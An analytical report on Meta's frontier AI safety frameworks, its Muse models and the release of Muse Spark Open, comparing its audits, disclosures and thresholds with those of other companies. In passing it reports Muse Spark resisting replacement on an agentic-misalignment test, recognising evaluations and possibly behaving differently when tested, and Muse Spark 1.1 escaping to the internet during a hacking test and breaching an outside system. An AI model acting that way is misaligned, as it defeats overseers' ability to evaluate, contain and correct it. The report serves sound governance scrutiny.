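Under the 2025 framework, Meta makes every decision about a model itself, and Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to an independent audit. G42, by contrast, promised an annual external audit, and Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to whether it had followed its procedures. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

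Without an auditor, outsiders depend on what Meta publishes, and it published little about Llama 4. The Future of Life Institute compared Llama 4's model card with those of other companies. On chemical and biological weapons, Meta reported that experts had designed tests and tried to provoke dangerous answers, but gave no details or results. On cybersecurity, it listed the abilities it had examined, such as automating attacks and exploiting software flaws, but gave no figures. Anthropic had described more than ten biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4, with human and AI results for comparison, and OpenAI had reported on about 100 hacking challenges for its o3 model.

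Meta disclosed more before it had a framework, when its researchers published the results of their hacking experiments with Llama 3.1. The Llama 4 model card does not show how close the model came to the high tier or what evidence persuaded Meta's leaders to release it.

Open weights partly make up for this, since outsiders can test Llama 4 and might find that Meta had underestimated it. But such tests cannot show whether Meta followed its own procedure, and outsiders cannot run them on a model that Meta keeps in-house.

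Employees might also report a breach, but Meta had no public whistleblowing policy at the time of the winter index. Its code of conduct does mention a reporting line run by another company. The summer panel had raised past incidents of retaliation against Meta employees who voiced concerns.

### What the law requires

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover models that the company uses only internally and explain how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change. The state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

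Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The case would be fairly simple if Meta skipped an assessment it had promised. Proving that Meta had released a model that belonged in the high tier would be much harder, because the 2025 framework leaves the meaning of "significant" uplift to Meta's own experts. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague. It does not require an independent audit, and $1 million is a small sum for Meta.

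The European Union gives a regulator a larger role. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, so they cannot simply choose their own standard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter.

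Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. The act still applies to Meta, but the company has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Future of Life Institute was still urging Meta to sign in December 2025. In the summer it had found that, of the companies it graded from G7 countries, only Meta and xAI had not submitted a report on their risk management under the G7's voluntary scheme.

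### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two of Meta's competitors let outsiders examine their work from inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

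OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's plan involves more organisations than Anthropic's, which gives a single organisation unusually broad access.

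Neither company has announced that its assessors can stop a release, and both arrangements depend on the company's consent. Still, assessors with access to internal records can compare what a company does with what it has promised, which SaferAI and the institute could not do.

It is unclear whether Meta has a similar arrangement, and its 2025 framework did not commit it to one. Assessors of an open-weight model would need to finish their work before release. Developers of such models can accept outside scrutiny. In the winter index, the Future of Life Institute singled out Z.AI, which also releases its weights, as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. Z.AI also had outsiders assess its models before it used them widely internally.

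## The 2026 rewrite and the release of Muse Spark Open

By the time Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors in, Meta had rewritten its framework and stopped releasing the weights of its best models. In a July 2025 letter on superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He also said that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly. The Decoder, an AI news site, took the letter to mean that Meta would probably not release its most advanced models the way it had released Llama.

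### From Llama to Muse

Meta reorganised its AI labs after critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark tests, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its cofounder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed model, which worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

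Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with a small model, Muse Glimmer. According to the model card, which arpecious reproduces in *Optime 30B*, Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, training it to imitate the larger model. Wang also promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed the change to the surging cost of running AI and businesses' desire for control over their models.

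That month, Zuckerberg gave a more principled reason in *The Future is for Everyone*, calling balance of power "the foundation of safety". He had in effect said the same in 2024, when he was mostly worried about criminals and hostile states. This time he argued against AI developers who think the technology is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. He wrote that nobody has an objective answer to what makes a good life, so people should direct superintelligence for themselves.

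However, access to AI does not give people control over it. Meta would run the personal agents, free versions and auctions for extra computing power that Zuckerberg describes, so their users would depend on Meta much as Meta once depended on Apple. Open weights do spread control, but to attackers as well. A balance of power may not help much against a biological weapon, because one attacker could do damage that many well-equipped defenders cannot undo.

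### What Meta changed in the framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the 2025 framework. The next day, in the post *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "more rigorous" and applied it to both open and closed models.

| | 2025 framework | April 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical tier | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
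| High tier | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Main test | "Uniquely enable" for critical, significant uplift for high | "Substantially contribute" |
| Risks | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who decides | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Reporting | No set report | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

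The new wording for the two upper tiers suggests a larger retreat than Meta made. The 2025 text already allowed Meta to proceed in both tiers once its mitigations were good enough, and the new text still does. Meta did give up a clear default, however. Under "stop", a team knows what to do while the evidence is uncertain, whereas "develop with mitigations" implies that the work will continue.

Meta also loosened the rules on access. In 2025 it limited access to models in each of these tiers to a small group of staff, but it now promises "heightened access controls" for both with no such limit. The table of tiers allows Meta to develop critical models if the risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vague, but the text below the table is stricter and requires safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate.

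The test for entering the tiers became stricter. A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, even if a competitor's model would have served the attacker just as well. This closes the gap between the old high and critical tiers. "Uniquely enable" remains one route into the critical tier, but a model also qualifies if it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario while Meta is still developing it. This second route applies whatever form of release Meta plans, so Meta can't avoid it by planning a narrower release, as Stein-Perlman feared it could under the old rules.

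Overall, the rewrite puts more models above moderate risk but requires less of Meta by default when a model is rated that high. Whether that makes the framework stricter depends on how hard it is to bring a model back down to moderate, which depends on Meta's standard for a sufficient mitigation.

### Officers, reports and loss of control

Meta has named two officers, which answers the complaint that nobody knew who had authority to decide. But one of them, Chief AI Officer Wang, approves releases while also leading Meta's effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Employees can report breaches in confidence, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. Their reports go to an internal governance team and to the same two officers, who may have made the decision being reported. Meta still does not commit to an independent audit.

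The preparedness reports are a bigger improvement. Meta promises that each one will give the model's tier before mitigations, the test results, comparisons with similar models and the reasons for release. It must update the report after a major incident or when it releases the weights of a previously closed model. The Future of Life Institute moved Meta from sixth place to fourth in its summer 2026 index, before Meta released the weights of any large Muse model.

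On loss of control, Meta chose two outcomes it thought it could measure: losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, or to monitor it in use. A model gets closer scrutiny if, for example, it can consistently do software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. For models that reach this point, Meta gives sample limits on bad behaviour, including a score of at most 50% on a test of "agentic misalignment", which covers behaviour such as resisting replacement.

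That limit is lenient. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives Muse Spark a score of 47.7% on the test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 1.1%, so Meta could do far better than its own example required.

A few weeks later, Muse Spark 1.1 reached the public internet during a hacking test and broke into an outside organisation's systems. Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August. In a letter to Zuckerberg, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how Meta contained its models, how it monitored them for problems and who could authorise weaker safeguards during a test. She cited reports that a "misconfiguration" was the cause.

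Meta had rated the model's loss-of-control risk as moderate in July. The break-in does not prove that rating wrong, because Meta had given the model a hacking task and it may have attacked the wrong target. But it does show a gap in the framework, which has no threshold for Meta losing its ability to contain a model. Meta lists this as a subject for further research.

### A baseline without AI, except in uplift studies

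Meta no longer includes existing AI models in the baseline for its "net new" criterion, which helps decide what the framework covers. An outcome now qualifies if nobody could achieve it today "without access to general-purpose AI". The cyber scenarios similarly compare an attack's cost and speed with what would be feasible if frontier AI did not exist.

But Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group can use "existing AI models". The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. If a new model makes a task much easier than textbooks do, but no easier than last year's model does, the outcome stays in the framework while the uplift study finds no uplift. A baseline that rises with each release therefore remains a problem wherever Meta relies on such a study to choose a tier.

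It matters less in cybersecurity, where Meta now uses fixed thresholds. Meta first gives a model simple capture-the-flag challenges, with ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category is rated moderate. Otherwise, it is treated as high until Meta has tested it on harder tasks. It stays high if, for instance, it completes even one attack on a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. The harder tasks also include automating a single step that currently holds attackers back, which partly addresses the Center for AI Policy's concern about models that help with only one stage of an attack.

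These numbers make the framework easier to check, because an outsider with the weights could run a similar test and dispute Meta's result.

### How many unsafe answers Meta would accept

BioTIER tests whether a model refuses to give information that could help someone develop biological weapons. As an example of its standard, Meta would accept a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time under normal conditions and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks, such as prompts written to trick the model.

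On a test of 100 questions, such a model could give 20 unsafe answers to someone who simply asked, and 60 to someone who used the attacks. The second figure could be higher, because the wording is ambiguous. Meta may mean that the model must resist every attack on the same 40 questions, or that it must resist each attack on at least 40 questions, which could differ between attacks. Under the second reading, two attacks that each succeed on 60 questions could together get unsafe answers to all 100.

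An attacker who got an unsafe answer would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon. Meta calls the figures illustrative, says it may raise them for more capable models, and also requires other evidence. Some models score below the 80% mark. Meta reported BioTIER scores of 98.0% for Muse Spark, 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 40% mark is harder to defend, because a serious attacker is unlikely to stop at plain questions.

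Passing BioTIER shows little about the safety of an open release, because a user with the weights can train the refusals away. Meta acknowledges this. When it plans to release weights, it commits to considering adversaries who retrain the model, and to training the model in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in much the same way before releasing it, but Meta's 2025 framework had no equally clear requirement. If Meta applies the new requirement strictly, it is the most important improvement in the 2026 framework.

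### Muse Spark before and after mitigations

Muse Spark was the first model Meta assessed under the new framework. Before mitigations, Meta put the model in the high tier for chemical and biological risks, because the company could not rule out that a public release would materially help an attacker. After mitigations, Meta rated the risk as moderate or lower and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

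The report runs to more than 150 pages, compared with the few lines on catastrophic risk in Llama 4's model card, and includes results unfavourable to Meta. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in use. Meta found evidence of such effects in 3 of the 20 evaluations it checked, but those three did not measure dangerous abilities or affect the decision to release the model.

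Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), published in June for a variant of the model, reached much the same conclusion about chemistry and biology. By July the cyber risk had grown too. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that the new version solved 92.9% of Cybench's hacking challenges on the first attempt, up from 65.4%. Muse Spark 1.1 remained weak at long, realistic attacks, completing 0.5% of one set, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5.

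| Model | Form of release | Chemical and biological tier before mitigations | Cyber tier before mitigations | Result after mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Closed | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | Closed | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Open weights | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | "Met the thresholds" for release |

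The move from high to moderate is plausible for the closed versions. Meta trained them to refuse, added systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitored users' activity over time for suspicious patterns. It described the safeguards for version 1.1 as tailored to its API. It measured the original Muse Spark's refusal scores on the complete system, including the protections around the model. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without most of these safeguards.

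### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it had developed from version 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and can run on two powerful Apple desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training because of the risks specific to open weights. It reported strong safeguards, referred readers to a model card for detailed results, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It is unclear whether that report has appeared.

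The announcement omits the model's tier before mitigations, which is the most important fact for judging an open release. Meta determines that tier partly by testing a version without refusal training, which is similar to what an attacker gets by stripping the refusals from downloaded weights. The tier before mitigations is therefore a better guide to an open model's danger than the tier after them.

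Muse Spark Open seems likely to have been rated high for chemical and biological risks, since the original Muse Spark and version 1.1 both reached that tier, though Meta could have removed dangerous knowledge from the open version. If the rating was high, the April framework would have required Meta to show that its mitigations reduce the risk to moderate even when an attacker retrains the model. Extra safety training could achieve that only if it survived the retraining, and no safeguard did in Hossain and colleagues' tests on much smaller models. Tampering with Muse Spark Open would cost more than tampering with those models, but it would not require unusual software, since Meta recommends a tool for fine-tuning it.

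It is also unclear which rules Meta applied. Meta evaluated the model under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a name it had not used in April. It did not explain the difference in the announcement, so the thresholds may have changed. Meta's claim that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires" therefore does not by itself show that the model would have passed in April.

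Meta's best defence is that attackers may already have had something nearly as useful. In its April report, Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on steps that usually hold attackers back. The strongest of them scored 56.3% on biological threats, compared with Muse Spark's 50.0%, and both scored 92.0% on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 66.7% to 53.3%. These results make it doubtful that releasing the original Muse Spark would have added much danger, but they are weaker evidence about a later and probably stronger version. Under the "substantially contribute" test, Meta also cannot excuse a model simply because a rival's is as dangerous.

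The timing of the full report weakens Meta's new promise of transparency. In April, Meta promised to publish preparedness reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which does not clearly require publication before deployment. For an open model, a report published after the weights are released comes too late to change the decision to release them.

### Why Meta kept Muse Wonder closed

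Three days before Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, through its API. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model as part of the company's most capable series. Meta had avoided committing to open weights for some time. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open that model (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It also did not say on launch day whether it would open Muse Wonder (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

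By 21 October, Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, with Wang citing security and performance, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. It is unclear from those reasons whether the framework ruled out an open release or Meta made a business decision that the framework would have allowed. The EU's AI Act gave Meta little incentive to open the model because, as Constantin pointed out, its exemption for open-source models does not extend to frontier models.

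Keeping the newest model closed and opening an older one gives Meta time to see how people misuse a model before releasing its weights. It also departs from Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, in which he expected Llama to lead the field and wanted everyone to have models of roughly the same generation.
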